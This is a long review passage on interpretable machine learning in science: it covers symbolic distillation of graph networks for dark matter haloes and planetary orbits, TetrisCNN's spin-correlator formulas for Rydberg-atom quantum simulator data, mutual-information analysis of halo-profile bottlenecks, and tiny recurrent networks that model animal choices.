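The formula was new and beat the hand-designed one, but the paper's conclusion goes too far in calling it "a new law for cosmological dark matter". It had seven constants to the other's three, and nobody had derived it or tested it on another simulation or on real haloes. In Gambhir and colleagues' terms, it was interpretable without being explainable. Other formulas may also fit equally well. Quanta Magazine's *Powerful 'Machine Scientists' Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* reports a finding by Roger Guimerà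 and Marta Sales-Pardo that, above a certain level of noise, even an ideal search can't identify the equation behind the data.

The NeurIPS referees mostly liked the halo example. One knew of no earlier work that had searched for new physical laws with neural networks and symbolic regression and taken the answers seriously, but another admitted they lacked the expertise to judge the formula. Two also complained about the lack of comparisons with other methods. Later descriptions are more modest. Quanta Magazine calls the halo formula an early proof of concept, and Tan and colleagues, including Cranmer, call it a previously unknown empirical formula and cite only the 2020 paper for it.

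The procedure is more widely used than the formula. *A universal equation to predict Ω_m from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023) trains a graph network with a small latent space to predict the density of matter in the universe from the positions and velocities of haloes, then fits formulas to the network's parts. Most such work still relies on simulations. In *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, Jespersen (2026) found that only one in six articles outside instrumentation applied graph networks to real data.

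### Orbits in the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained the network on 30 years of positions from NASA's HORIZONS system and kept another three years for validation. The network was not given the masses, so they assigned each body an adjustable number v and fitted it together with the weights during training.

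Removing the node function removes the unknown matrix A. Instead, the network adds up the messages to a body and divides the sum by the body's fitted number v, following Newton's second law. It also calculates only one message per pair and uses its negative for the other body, following the third law. Together, these rules make each message a force rather than an acceleration. If body j accelerates body i by Gmⱼ/r², the message from j to i must have size vᵢGmⱼ/r², and the message from i to j must have size vⱼGmᵢ/r². The two sizes must be equal, so vᵢ/vⱼ = mᵢ/mⱼ, which means the fitted numbers are proportional to the masses. Fixing the Sun's v at 1 sets the scale.

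Symbolic regression on 500 of the learned messages gave

F = −GM₁M₂r/r³,

where the r in the numerator is the displacement vector. This is Newton's law of gravity. The masses from the network had an average error of 9.1%. When Lemos and colleagues put the formula into the network in place of the message function and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network, whose predictions drifted away from the true orbits after several months. With the refitted masses it did as well as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

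The remaining errors in the masses arose because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so the mass can be estimated only from the body's pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and small moons such as Phoebe hardly pull on anything, so their masses were the hardest to estimate.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the result depended on assuming Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. They also gave the search the distance as an extra input. The search still had to find how the force depends on the two masses and the distance. This was a real test, since the search could have returned another power of the distance. But the "real data" were not fully independent of the answer, because NASA calculates its tables with a gravitational model fitted to observations. The orbits therefore already followed Newton's law, apart from small relativistic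 corrections.

### When one function is split over several parts

Tan and colleagues give two conditions for this kind of distillation to work. The part of the network being distilled must have few inputs, because the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of variables. It must also contain a whole function. Without suitable constraints, a network may spread a single relationship over several components, and a formula for one component can then be accurate but meaningless by itself. They contrast graph networks with transformers trained on planetary orbits, which predicted accurately but did not recover Newton's law.

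The missing m₁ is a mild example of the same problem. Acceleration is force divided by the receiver's mass, and the network can do this division in either the message function or the node function. Lemos and colleagues removed this choice by fixing the division in advance, which they could do only because they already knew Newton's second law.

Another experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that a narrow layer can confine a function to one part of a network without making its formula recognisable. They gave the network ten random mixtures of the three variables of the Lorenz system, which is chaotic. A linear encoder compressed the mixtures to three numbers, a small network predicted how those numbers would change, and a linear decoder converted the prediction back. Since the encoder and decoder could only form weighted sums, the small network had to contain all the nonlinear dynamics. The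 formulas fitted to it still looked different from the Lorenz equations, partly because the encoder could choose any linear mixture of the variables. The formulas' squared error was almost twice the network's on the training trajectory, but they predicted 200 new trajectories much better than the network did, a pattern similar to the halo formula's.

When part of a network is too complicated to have a short formula, Tan and colleagues suggest fitting a separate formula near each input of interest. This makes the search easier, but a local formula can leave out variables that matter elsewhere. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026), which applies graph networks to materials and chemistry, instead keeps one formula and adds a linear correction, trained on the difference between the formula and the original network. The corrected model can be accurate even when the formula is poor, so researchers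 who want to interpret the formula should also measure its error without the correction.

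## Spin correlations from quantum simulator data

Cybiński and colleagues used noisy laboratory measurements of atoms, whereas most of the data in the earlier cases came from simulations. Their network, TetrisCNN, is named after the differently shaped patterns of spins it detects. Like Wetzel and Scherzer's correlation probing network, it averages a local function over the grid. Because every spin is also either +1 or −1, each bottleneck output has an exact formula.

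### Two experiments with trapped atoms

A quantum simulator is a set of controllable particles that physicists arrange to behave like the model they want to study. In both experiments, a grid of focused laser beams held rubidium atoms in place. The experiments used Rydberg states, in which an atom is so highly excited that it strongly affects other atoms several micrometres away.

The first data set comes from *Programmable quantum simulation of 2D antiferromagnets with hundreds of Rydberg atoms* (Scholl, Schuler and colleagues, 2020). It uses an 8 × 8 grid of atoms that follows a quantum version of the Ising model. An atom counts as down in its ground state and up in an excited Rydberg state. All atoms started in the ground state, and over about 6 microseconds (µs) a changing laser field made excitation increasingly favourable. Two excited neighbours repel each other strongly, so the atoms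 tended towards antiferromagnetic order, a checkerboard in which every second atom is excited. About 2.5% of the runs ended in a perfect checkerboard.

In *Continuous Symmetry Breaking in a Two-dimensional Rydberg Array*, Chen, Bornet and colleagues (2022) used a 6 × 7 grid of atoms to realise the XY model, whose spins tend to align in the XY plane. The spins started in a checkerboard pattern along the Z direction, which an extra laser field on every second atom favoured. As the field faded, the checkerboard disappeared and the spins aligned in the plane.

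Each run ends with a measurement that finds every atom either up or down, giving a grid of +1s and −1s called a snapshot. The measurement destroys the quantum state, so every snapshot needs a new run. The Ising snapshots show the spins along Z at 28 times between 0.6 and 6 µs, with at least 297 snapshots per time. In the XY experiment, each run measured the spins along either X or Z, so Cybiński and colleagues arbitrarily paired X and Z snapshots within the same stage of the sweep.

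The snapshots contain errors from preparing and detecting the atoms, and the open edges of the small grids also affect the patterns. The sweeps were too fast for the atoms to reach thermal equilibrium, so the argument that an Ising magnet's energy contains everything a classifier needs does not apply.

### Labels from five unsupervised methods

A classifier needs labels, but Cybiński and colleagues wanted to find the transition without knowing the phases. They first used five methods for finding a change in unlabelled data.

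Schlömer and Bohrdt (2023) explain learning by confusion in *Fluctuation based interpretable analysis scheme for quantum many-body snapshots*. The method labels the snapshots before and after a chosen moment as two classes, trains a classifier on them, and repeats this for every other moment. The task is trivial when the moment lies at either end, because all snapshots then have the same label, and easy when the moment coincides with a real change. In between, similar snapshots have different labels and the accuracy falls. Plotted against the chosen moment, the accuracy therefore forms a W whose middle peak marks the transition.

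Another method trains a network to predict a control setting of the experiment from a snapshot, and looks for the point where the average prediction changes fastest. Two other methods compress each snapshot to a few numbers and cluster the results. The fifth method compares the whole distributions of snapshots at different times.

For the XY data, all five methods placed the change between 0.5 and 0.75 µs. For the Ising data, four placed it between 1.0 and 1.2 µs, and learning by confusion gave a broader range of 0.8 to 1.2 µs. Cybiński and colleagues then labelled the snapshots as earlier or later than 0.625 µs (XY) and 1.1 µs (Ising). The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations, because two of them used TetrisCNN itself and all five searched the same data for the most obvious change.

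### One branch for each pattern

TetrisCNN has five parallel branches, one for each pattern that fits into a 2 × 2 square: a single site, two neighbours, two diagonal sites, three sites in an L, and the full square. (Rotated versions count as the same pattern.) Each branch applies a small network to its pattern at every position on the grid and averages the results into one number. These five numbers form the bottleneck, and an ordinary task network predicts the class from them. Wetzel and Scherzer had to retrain their network for each patch size, whereas TetrisCNN trains all the patterns together and uses a penalty to choose among them.

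The penalty adds λ|f| to the loss for each branch, where f is the branch's output. λ is 0.001 for one site, 0.1 for two, 10 for three and 1,000 for four. A large pattern therefore lowers the total loss only if it improves the classification enough to outweigh its penalty.

A branch can partly avoid the penalty by making its output smaller, since the task network can multiply it back up. The size of an output is therefore a poor measure of its importance. This shrinking seems to have happened in the XY network. The published coefficients imply that a change of 1 in a two-spin correlator changed its branch's output by less than 0.1, whereas the same change in magnetisation changed the output of the lightly penalised single-site branch by about 1.

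Unused branches also never reach exactly zero, because the training algorithm keeps pushing them back and forth across it in steps whose size depends on the learning rate. With a fixed learning rate of 0.01, the unused branches in the XY network stayed as large as the weakest useful ones. Cybiński and colleagues therefore halved the learning rate whenever progress stalled, which made the unused branches shrink while the useful ones stayed in place.

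### Why every branch is a sum of spin correlators

A spin correlator is the product of the spins in a fixed pattern, averaged over all positions of the pattern. The magnetisation m is the correlator of a single site. To see why a branch can compute nothing but sums of correlators, take a pattern of two neighbouring spins, s and s′, and let h(s, s′) be whatever function the branch has learned. There are only four possible inputs, so we can write h as

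h(s, s′) = ¼(1 + s)(1 + s′)h(+,+) + ¼(1 + s)(1 − s′)h(+,−) + ¼(1 − s)(1 + s′)h(−,+) + ¼(1 − s)(1 − s′)h(−,−).

For any input, one of the four products in front is 1 and the others are 0, so the sum selects the correct value of h. Multiplying out the brackets gives the form already used for the 1 × 2 Ising network,

h(s, s′) = A + Bs + B′s′ + Css′,

where, for example, C = ¼[h(+,+) − h(+,−) − h(−,+) + h(−,−)]. Averaged over all positions, this again becomes a constant plus multiples of the magnetisation and the neighbour correlator, e, apart from small differences at the edges of the grid.

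The formula for h is its Boolean Fourier expansion, which has one term for every subset of the spins. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) proves that this expansion exists and is unique for any number of spins.

A ReLU neuron that computes max(0, s + s′) outputs 2 if both spins are up and 0 otherwise. This equals ½(1 + s + s′ + ss′), so the neuron mixes the magnetisation with the neighbour correlator. Adding the output of a second neuron, max(0, −s − s′), cancels the single-spin terms and leaves 1 + ss′. A branch can therefore isolate a correlator with two neurons, and if it does not, a linear regression on the correlators recovers the exact mixture.

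Wetzel and Scherzer used a Taylor series instead. They wrote that, because s² = 1, all higher-order terms "can be neglected", but these terms merge with the lower-order ones. For example, s³ equals s, yet neglecting everything above first order in h(s) = s³ would leave zero. Cybiński and colleagues mention a minor theoretical error in the 2017 derivation without saying where it is, and they probably mean this one. A Taylor series also requires a smooth function, which ReLU is not, while the Boolean expansion needs only the values at +1 and −1. The correction does not change the formulas for the magnetisation and the energy.

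### The cost of larger patterns

The number of terms grows quickly with filter size. A 3 × 3 filter contains 400 different subpatterns, counting shifted copies once, and a 4 × 4 filter contains 57,856. Cybiński and colleagues consider the regression efficient for filters up to 3 × 3 but computationally demanding for larger ones.

For snapshots from one measurement direction, the regression isn't strictly necessary. A 4 × 4 filter has 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer could feed in every one and calculate the coefficients directly, as with C above. Readability is the more serious limit, because a formula with tens of thousands of terms would explain very little.

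Cybiński and colleagues trained a version with filters of 1 × 1, 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and the whole grid to check whether they needed large patterns. The penalty suppressed the filters larger than 2 × 2 with little effect on accuracy. For the XY data, losing the 4 × 4 filter reduced accuracy by about 1%, so the larger patterns contained some useful information.

### The Ising network counts excited atoms

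The Ising network classified 99.14% of the validation snapshots correctly. Only three of the 28 measurement times are earlier than 1.1 µs, so with equal numbers of snapshots at each time, always answering "later" would already be right 89% of the time. (The actual numbers varied by up to a factor of ten.) Only the single-site branch survived, with the output

f = −4.626m + 0.954.

As with the 1 × 1 Ising network, the linear form was certain in advance, and training determined only which branch survived and where the boundary lay. The boundary was at f = −0.837, which corresponds to a magnetisation of 0.387. The positive sign suggests that the data represent the ground state as +1, since otherwise most atoms would have to be excited at the boundary. In that case, the whole network is equivalent to counting the excited atoms and outputs "later" if there are at least 20 out of 64.

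The formula shows that the network detected the loss of the initial polarisation, not the antiferromagnetic transition. Nearly all atoms start in their ground state, so the magnetisation is strong at first. The five unsupervised methods had detected its loss at about 1.1 µs, and the classifier learned this change from their labels. The checkerboard forms later. Scholl and colleagues track it with the staggered magnetisation, the difference between the numbers of excited atoms on the two halves of the checkerboard. In calculations for the array's ground state, the staggered magnetisation rises fastest at about 3.2 µs on a 6 × 6 grid and 2.6 µs on a 10 × 10 grid.

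None of the five methods detected this second change, even though it is visible in several correlators. Cybiński and colleagues leave the reason open. Without the formula, one could easily have mistaken an accuracy of 99% on data from an antiferromagnet for a detection of antiferromagnetic order.

Even with the boundary between labels at the right time, TetrisCNN could not have returned the staggered magnetisation, because its averaging treats all sites alike and cannot give the two halves of the checkerboard opposite signs. It could instead have used the neighbour correlator, which is −1 for a perfect checkerboard. Training a classifier with the boundary at about 3 µs would test whether it uses this correlator.

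### A boundary for the XY data

The XY network reached 93.54%, and three branches survived. Each mainly followed one correlator:

| Branch | Main correlator | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Single site | Magnetisation along X, m_X | 1.00 |
| Two neighbours | Neighbour correlator along Z, N | 0.97 |
| Two diagonal sites | Diagonal correlator along Z, D | 0.98 |

Including all the subpatterns raises every score to 1, as the expansion requires.

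With three bottleneck outputs, the decision boundary is a surface. Cybiński and colleagues approximated it by logistic regression, which classifies using a weighted sum of chosen terms. They used nine terms: the three outputs f₁, f₂ and f₃, their squares and their pairwise products. They fitted the regression to the classes that TetrisCNN predicted rather than the true labels, because the aim was to describe the network.

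To select terms, they added a penalty on the absolute values of the weights and gradually relaxed it. Four terms dominated: f₁², f₁, f₂ and f₃. The same four dominated for five networks with different random starts. Setting the fitted latent prediction to zero gave the boundary

0.05f₁² − 0.03f₁ − 0.9f₂ − f₃ + 0.03 = 0,

and replacing each output by its main correlator gave

0.68m_X² + 0.21m_X + N − 0.81D + 0.35 = 0.

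This approach does not depend on linearisation. It describes only where the latent prediction is zero, so the distortion elsewhere doesn't matter.

The quadratic formula agrees with the network 99.84% of the time according to the paper's main text, but 98.30% according to an appendix. The two figures may refer to the two versions of the formula, since replacing each output with one correlator loses some accuracy. Cybiński and colleagues also re-paired the X and Z snapshots at random ten times and trained a new network each time. The same three branches remained, and the coefficients above were within 1.2 standard deviations of the averages.

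### What the XY formula detects

In the initial checkerboard, neighbours are opposite and diagonal sites are equal, so N = −1 and D = 1. With m_X near zero, the left side of the formula is −1.46. Once the checkerboard disappears, N and D are close to zero and the left side is about +0.35. The formula therefore mainly detects the loss of the initial pattern, much as in the Ising case. A linear rule using only N and D matched 96.53% of the network's predictions.

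In this experiment, the checkerboard disappears at the same transition where the in-plane order appears, so its loss is a useful sign of the transition but doesn't prove that the new order exists. Chen and colleagues also switched off the field abruptly, which destroyed the checkerboard and left a very hot, disordered state without in-plane order. If N and D were near zero in those snapshots, as we expect, the formula would assign them to the same class as snapshots with in-plane order.

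The term m_X² is closer to the order parameter, which is the variance of m_X over many snapshots. In the ordered phase, the spins in one snapshot tend to align along a common direction, but this direction varies from run to run. Positive and negative values of m_X therefore cancel in the average, while their squares do not. The varying direction also explains why the single-site branch varied so much between snapshots after the transition. Although the branch processes one site at a time, the square of its average includes products of distant spins, because m_X² is the average of sᵢsⱼ over all pairs of sites.

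However, m_X is only weakly informative for single snapshots. With equal amounts of data, a network given only X snapshots reached 70.28%, one given only Z snapshots reached 91.19%, and one given both reached 93.07%. The X snapshots helped most near the transition, where adding m_X² to the formula reduced its disagreement with the network from about 3% to zero.

The linear term, 0.21m_X, is suspicious. The XY model has no preferred direction in the plane, so m_X = 0.5 and m_X = −0.5 should contribute equally, but in the formula they contribute 0.275 and 0.065. Cybiński and colleagues note that measurement errors gave m_X a small non-zero average and warn that a network could exploit such an artefact, which may explain the linear term.

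The rule from the network with only X snapshots has the same problem:

m_X² + 0.85m_X − 0.36 = 0.

The quadratic rule has solutions at m_X = 0.31 and m_X = −1.16. Because a magnetisation cannot be below −1, the rule is a threshold at 0.31 over the possible range, and strong negative magnetisation falls on the disordered side. Unless the printed coefficients are wrong, this network did not learn the squared magnetisation, although Cybiński and colleagues present the rule as consistent with the order parameter because it is quadratic.

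### Equally good models

Quite different models can predict the same data equally well. This is called the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which characters give incompatible but plausible accounts of one event. Noisy data tend to allow more such models.

Cybiński and colleagues varied the largest penalty. With a weak penalty, the networks used several combinations of branches. Once the largest λ exceeded about 0.1, only the branches described above remained, on average over ten random starts. The accuracy hardly changed, so the penalty mainly selected a simple model from many adequate ones.

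This choice affected which filters an earlier version of the network used. Cybiński, Enouen and colleagues (2024), in *Speak so a physicist can understand you!*, tested TetrisCNN on simulated data, including a chain of 150 quantum spins. With equal penalties for all patterns, it tended to use a three-spin filter together with a two-spin one. It switched to the single-site filter only when larger patterns were penalised much more heavily, and its predictions then got slightly worse. TetrisCNN's formulas are therefore simple by a standard that researchers chose in advance. The 2026 penalty counts spins, but a researcher could instead penalise the distance between them.

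Which correlators survive also depends on which ones help with the particular task, and they need not include the order parameter. In the Ising experiment, networks trained to predict the laser's detuning, which controls how favourable excitation is, again relied mostly on the single-site branch. Networks trained to predict the strength of the laser coupling suppressed that branch and used two-spin patterns.

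Counting rotated patterns as the same was also a choice. Without this symmetry requirement, the Ising result did not change, but the XY network kept five branches instead of three and was about one percentage point more accurate, mostly near the transition. The snapshots therefore contained some direction-dependent information that the simpler formula leaves out.

### Why symbolic regression was dropped

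The 2024 version used the search program PySR to find a formula for the whole network. For the spin chain measured along Y, with e as the average neighbour correlator, the predicted field was

107.985((e + 0.16)² − 0.067)² + 0.226,

with an R² of 1.00. The branch itself had a much simpler formula, 0.122e + 0.0015. Everything else in the long formula described how the task network had re-encoded e.

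In 2026, Cybiński and colleagues tested whether such formulas still hold for new kinds of input. They fitted formulas to the Ising network's latent prediction, then compared the formulas with that prediction on artificial grids, including uniform grids and checkerboards with four random flips each. The candidate formulas had almost the same classification accuracy but gave different values for the latent prediction, and a better fit to the measured data did not guarantee a better fit on other inputs. One quadratic formula scored 0.99 on the measured data but only 0.56 on the nearly uniform grids, while a linear one scored 0.50 on the measured data and 0.84 on those grids.

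The results were worse for a network that predicted the laser coupling strength. Three formulas scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the measured data, but between −5.9 and −7.1 on one family of artificial grids, which is far worse than predicting a constant. One formula reversed the order of the network's predictions on the uniform grids.

The fitted decision boundary, by contrast, reproduced every class on all the artificial grids. This was an easier test because four flips change the magnetisation of 64 spins by at most 0.125. The uniform grids and checkerboards therefore stay far from the boundary at 0.387, and even a badly misplaced threshold would classify them correctly. Still, the comparison supports fitting only the boundary when the class is all that matters. A network that predicts a continuous value has no boundary to fit, and Cybiński and colleagues offer no equally reliable replacement.

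### Other networks that look for correlators

The closest alternative is the correlator convolutional network, which Miles, Bohrdt and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Correlator Convolutional Neural Networks*. They objected to ReLU because it mixes correlators with different numbers of spins. Their network computes separate sums for single sites, pairs, triples and so on. A logistic classifier then combines the averages, and gradually relaxing a penalty shows which correlator orders matter most.

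Miles and colleagues used simulated snapshots from two competing theories of electrons moving in a magnetic background. Sums over four sites provided almost all the accuracy. To find the patterns, they looked for the largest weights in the trained filters. One filter had learned to detect the trail of displaced spins that one theory predicts behind a moving hole (an empty site). In TetrisCNN, ReLU mixes the correlators and regression separates them afterwards, so nobody has to inspect the filters. For the 3 × 3 filters that Miles and colleagues used, this regression would already involve hundreds of terms.

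Schlömer and Bohrdt combined the correlator network with learning by confusion and applied it to simulated snapshots of the Heisenberg model. The network relied on how much the neighbour correlations fluctuated between snapshots, as well as on their average. These fluctuations contain products of distant pairs, so a small filter again captured long-range behaviour indirectly.

This indirect access has limits. *Interpretable correlator Transformer for image-like quantum matter data* (2024) argues that small filters prevent correlator networks from detecting hidden or non-local order efficiently, and uses a transformer instead. Cybiński and colleagues similarly acknowledge that when a transition depends on long-range correlations, TetrisCNN can estimate the smallest relevant scale but can no longer give a fully readable formula.

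## Bottlenecks read without a formula: dark matter haloes and animal choices

Fitting a formula to a bottleneck output is impractical when there are millions of inputs, or when the input is a long history of events. Cosmologists have instead measured how much information each bottleneck neuron shares with known properties of dark matter haloes, and neuroscientists have plotted how a bottleneck neuron's value changes from one decision to the next.

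### From a density map to a profile

The density profile ρ(r) of a halo is its average density at distance r from the centre. Cosmologists usually describe it with the Navarro–Frenk–White (NFW) formula,

ρ(r) = ρₛ / [(r/rₛ)(1 + r/rₛ)²],

which falls roughly as 1/r near the centre and as 1/r³ further out. It has two parameters, a density ρₛ and a radius rₛ. The formula fits simulated haloes well as far as the virial radius, the conventional edge of a halo, within which the average density is 200 times that of the Universe. It fails further out, where matter is still falling in.

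*Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles* (Lucie-Smith, Peiris and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to find how many numbers are needed to describe a halo's density profile. The encoder takes a cube of 131 × 131 × 131 densities around the halo's centre, about 2.2 million values, and compresses them into the values of a few latent neurons. The decoder takes these values and a radius r and predicts the density at r. The design follows SciNet, with the radius as the question and the same penalty to keep the latent neurons few and independent.

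The team trained on about 18,000 haloes from three simulations and tested on a fourth. Their graphics cards could not hold a cube that was both large and detailed enough for all radii, so they trained one network on profiles up to the virial radius and another on profiles up to twice that radius.

For profiles up to the virial radius, two latent neurons were enough to make the predictions about as accurate as fits of the NFW formula, which also has two parameters. Using one neuron gave larger errors, and adding a third gave no significant improvement. For profiles up to twice the virial radius, the network needed three neurons, and a fourth hardly changed the predictions.

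### Mutual information

To find out what the latent neurons meant, Lucie-Smith and colleagues calculated their mutual information with the density at each radius. The mutual information of two quantities x and y is

MI = ∬ p(x, y) ln[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] dx dy,

where p(x, y) is the probability density of the pair, and p(x) and p(y) are those of the separate quantities. The fraction compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if x and y were independent. For independent quantities the fraction is always 1, so the mutual information is zero. If x reveals only whether y is above or below its median, the mutual information is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For two normally distributed quantities, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.14 nats and a correlation of 0.9 to 0.83 nats.

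An invertible distortion φ does not change the mutual information. Where φ stretches the scale of x by a factor of two, p(x, y) and p(x) both halve, so the fraction p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y)) stays the same. A neuron therefore has the same mutual information with any other quantity whether it encodes a halo's mass, the logarithm of the mass or its cube. This holds even when φ is far from a straight line.

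The estimate from a finite sample is less robust than the exact quantity. The 2022 study estimated p(x, y) by replacing each halo's pair of values with a small smooth bump and adding up the bumps. Bumps that are too narrow make chance clusters look like a real dependence, and bumps that are too wide blur out a real one. With a fixed bump width, a strong distortion would also change the estimate. The team repeated the calculation with bumps 0.5 and 1.5 times as wide, and their conclusions stayed the same.

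### Reading three neurons

Plotting the mutual information against radius shows which part of the density profile each neuron describes. One neuron, which we can call the normalisation neuron, shared the most information with the density at about 0.3 virial radii. A second, the outer neuron, shared the most with the density beyond the virial radius. The third, the inner neuron, had its strongest additional effect inside the halo, close to the virial radius.

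Lucie-Smith and colleagues also varied one neuron at a time, keeping the other two fixed, and looked at the predicted profile. Changing the normalisation neuron raised or lowered the density at every radius, even though this neuron shared little information with the density in the outskirts. A neuron can affect the density despite low mutual information, because mutual information also depends on how much haloes differ in other respects. In the outskirts, differences in infalling matter hide the effect of the normalisation.

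The neurons shared only about 0.01 nats of information with one another, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.14 for normally distributed values. Near-independence alone doesn't guarantee that each neuron holds a separate physical quantity, as the theorems on nonlinear mixing show. Comparison with known quantities provides better evidence. The normalisation neuron shared a lot of information with the virial radius, and the inner neuron shared some with the concentration, which is the virial radius divided by rₛ. Most of the information in the outer neuron was absent from both NFW parameters.

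### What the profile retains of a halo's past

Lucie-Smith, Peiris and Pontzen (2023), in *Explaining dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks*, compared the neurons with each halo's growth history, which the network had never received. They traced the haloes back through 91 saved moments of the simulations. For each moment, they calculated the mutual information between each neuron and the halo's mass relative to its final mass, and between each neuron and the halo's growth rate. This time they estimated the probability densities with mixtures of normal distributions, which also gave error bars.

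The normalisation neuron had 2.07 nats of mutual information with the present mass, equivalent to a correlation of 0.99 between normally distributed quantities. The inner neuron reflected both the halo's early growth and its later growth rate. To separate the two, the team calculated the mutual information for the density itself, which reflected the early growth at 0.1 virial radii and the later growth rate at 0.9. One neuron can describe both because, among haloes of equal mass, those with denser cores are less dense near the edge.

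The outer neuron reflected growth over roughly the last five billion years, about the time matter takes to cross a halo. Cosmologists already knew that early growth is related to the density of the core, and they had linked recent growth to the splashback radius, where infalling matter reaches the furthest point of its first orbit. But their formulas for the outskirts had several parameters. The new result was that a single number is enough to describe the outskirts, and that it reflects the recent growth rate.

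The network found a number that changes the shape of the halo's outskirts, and the researchers recognised the effect of splashback in it. The 2022 paper goes further and says the network discovered the splashback boundary, which is less accurate.

The NFW concentration, which comes from an ordinary two-parameter fit, shared more information with a halo's early growth than the inner neuron did. The network's advantage was in the outskirts, which the NFW formula does not cover.

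All these haloes contained only dark matter. Lucie-Smith and colleagues expected that gas and stars would require at most one additional neuron, but had not yet tested this. In the talk *Explainable AI in (Astro)physics*, Lucie-Smith (2025) describes applications of the same framework to galaxies and to the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the Universe.

### Predicting an animal's next choice

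In a common experiment on learning, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the two swap without warning. A classical model of such behaviour, Q-learning, keeps a value Q for each option. After each choice, it moves the value of the chosen option towards the reward r, which is 1 or 0:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where α is the learning rate. The larger the difference between the two values, the more likely the model is to choose the better option.

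Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, replaced such hand-made rules with recurrent networks, training a separate one for each animal to predict its next choice. A recurrent network processes the trials in order and passes the values of its neurons from each trial to the next. Many of their networks had only one to four recurrent neurons. Everything a network retains about earlier trials has to pass through these neurons, so they form a bottleneck between trials.

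In all the animal datasets, the networks predicted held-out choices better than every classical model with the same number of changing variables. The comparison covered more than 30 classical models. Two neurons worked best for the monkeys, and four for mice in a more complicated task. Networks with 5 to 20 neurons predicted human choices best, though those with two to four already did better than classical models of equal size.

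Ji-An and colleagues describe some of the gains as "numerically modest". The networks were also more flexible than the classical models. A network with one or two neurons has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, whereas a classical model has about 2 to 10 parameters. Testing on held-out choices prevents this flexibility from producing a false advantage, but the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the classical models.

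Most people in such experiments complete fewer than 200 trials, so the team first trained a large network on all participants, and then trained a tiny network to reproduce the large network's predicted probabilities for one person. In a test on one mouse, this cut the trials needed to beat the best classical model from 3,000 to 350.

### Plotting a preference against its change

Suppose the options are A and B. The animal's preference is

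L = ln(P(A)/P(B)),

which is the network's latent prediction. It is zero when the animal is indifferent, positive when it prefers A and negative when it prefers B. Ji-An and colleagues plotted L before each trial against ΔL, the change in L after the trial. They coloured the points by which option the animal chose and whether it got a reward, so each combination forms its own curve.

A Q-learning model with one variable gives straight lines,

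ΔL = α(L* − L),

where L* is the preference that would result from endless repetition of the same choice and outcome. The slope of the line gives the learning rate. With α = 0.3 and L* = 2, a rewarded choice of A moves L from 0 to 0.6, and from −2 to −0.8, so an unexpected reward has a larger effect. A Bayesian learner, which calculates how likely each option is to be the better one, gives curves instead. When it is already confident, an unexpected reward changes its preference only a little.

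The distortion φ is hardly a problem here. In a one-neuron network, the output layer only multiplies the neuron's value by one constant and adds another, so L is a straight-line function of that value. The data also determine the scale of L, because an animal sometimes chooses A and sometimes B after similar histories, and the network has to match those frequencies.

The plot for one monkey resembled Q-learning more than Bayesian inference. Unrewarded choices moved the preference towards indifference, and unexpected rewards changed it strongly. The plots also showed patterns that the classical models lacked:

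| Pattern in the plot | Interpretation | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Curved lines instead of straight ones | The learning rate depends on the current preference | Monkeys |
| Curves for unrewarded A and unrewarded B separate at strong preferences | The tendency to repeat a choice depends on the current preference | Monkeys |
| Rewards for A and rewards for B lead to unequal final preferences | Rewards favour one option | Monkeys |
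| Some rewards lead to indifference | Reward-induced indifference | Rats and mice |

Reward-induced indifference occurred in a two-stage task. Each option leads to its own state 80% of the time and otherwise to the other option's state, and the state determines the chance of a reward. Suppose an animal chooses A, reaches B's usual state and gets a reward. An animal using simple Q-learning would favour A again, while one that plans ahead would switch to B, which leads to the rewarding state more often. Several animals instead became indifferent between A and B. The strength of this effect correlated with how well the animals did the task (correlation 0.62). According to Ji-An and colleagues, none of the classical models showed the effect, although a mixture of Q-learning and planning could in principle produce it if their influences happened to cancel.

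The shape of a curve can also come from the network, because the equations of a single neuron allow only certain shapes, so the team tested the patterns directly in the choices. They also trained another network to distinguish sequences made by the tiny networks from sequences made by classical models, and applied it to the animals' real choices. They acknowledge that adaptive learning rates and biases towards one side were already established principles of learning, so the new finding is the particular form they take in these tasks.

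The plot can also show that one variable is not enough. Ji-An and colleagues applied it to an artificial agent with 48 recurrent neurons, trained to collect rewards in the two-stage task. For the same L and the same outcome, ΔL took several values, which lay on parallel lines, so the agent's next preference must have depended on something besides its current preference and the outcome. Apart from this, the plot resembled Bayesian inference, whereas earlier researchers had thought similar agents were planning with a learned model of the task.

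### Noisy bottlenecks between trials

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, start with more neurons and let a penalty close the unnecessary ones. Their network has five latent neurons, and a separate small network updates each of them after every trial by

z ← (1 − w)z + wu,

where z is the neuron's value, u is a target and w acts as a learning rate. Both u and w can depend on the last choice, the last reward and the other latent neurons.

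Each latent neuron, and each input to each small network, passes through its own noisy bottleneck, which multiplies the value by a learned number m and adds noise with a learned spread σ. Training uses the same penalty as SciNet, so a bottleneck that doesn't help the predictions closes and passes on only noise. After training, the open bottlenecks show which quantities the network stores and what each one depends on. Researchers can get this wiring diagram without fitting a formula, then plot each neuron's new value against its old one.

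Miller and colleagues first tested the method on 500,000 choices by an artificial Q-learner. Two latent neurons stayed open, and each changed only when the learner chose the corresponding option. In another test, the learner kept a running average of all rewards and used it to adjust its preference between the options. The network again recovered the learner's structure, with one neuron that depended only on rewards and another that depended on choices, rewards and the first neuron.

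Ordinary networks with two neurons often recovered the Q-learner's two values but mixed the variables of the other artificial learner. The networks of Ji-An and colleagues had extra constraints that may help keep such variables separate.

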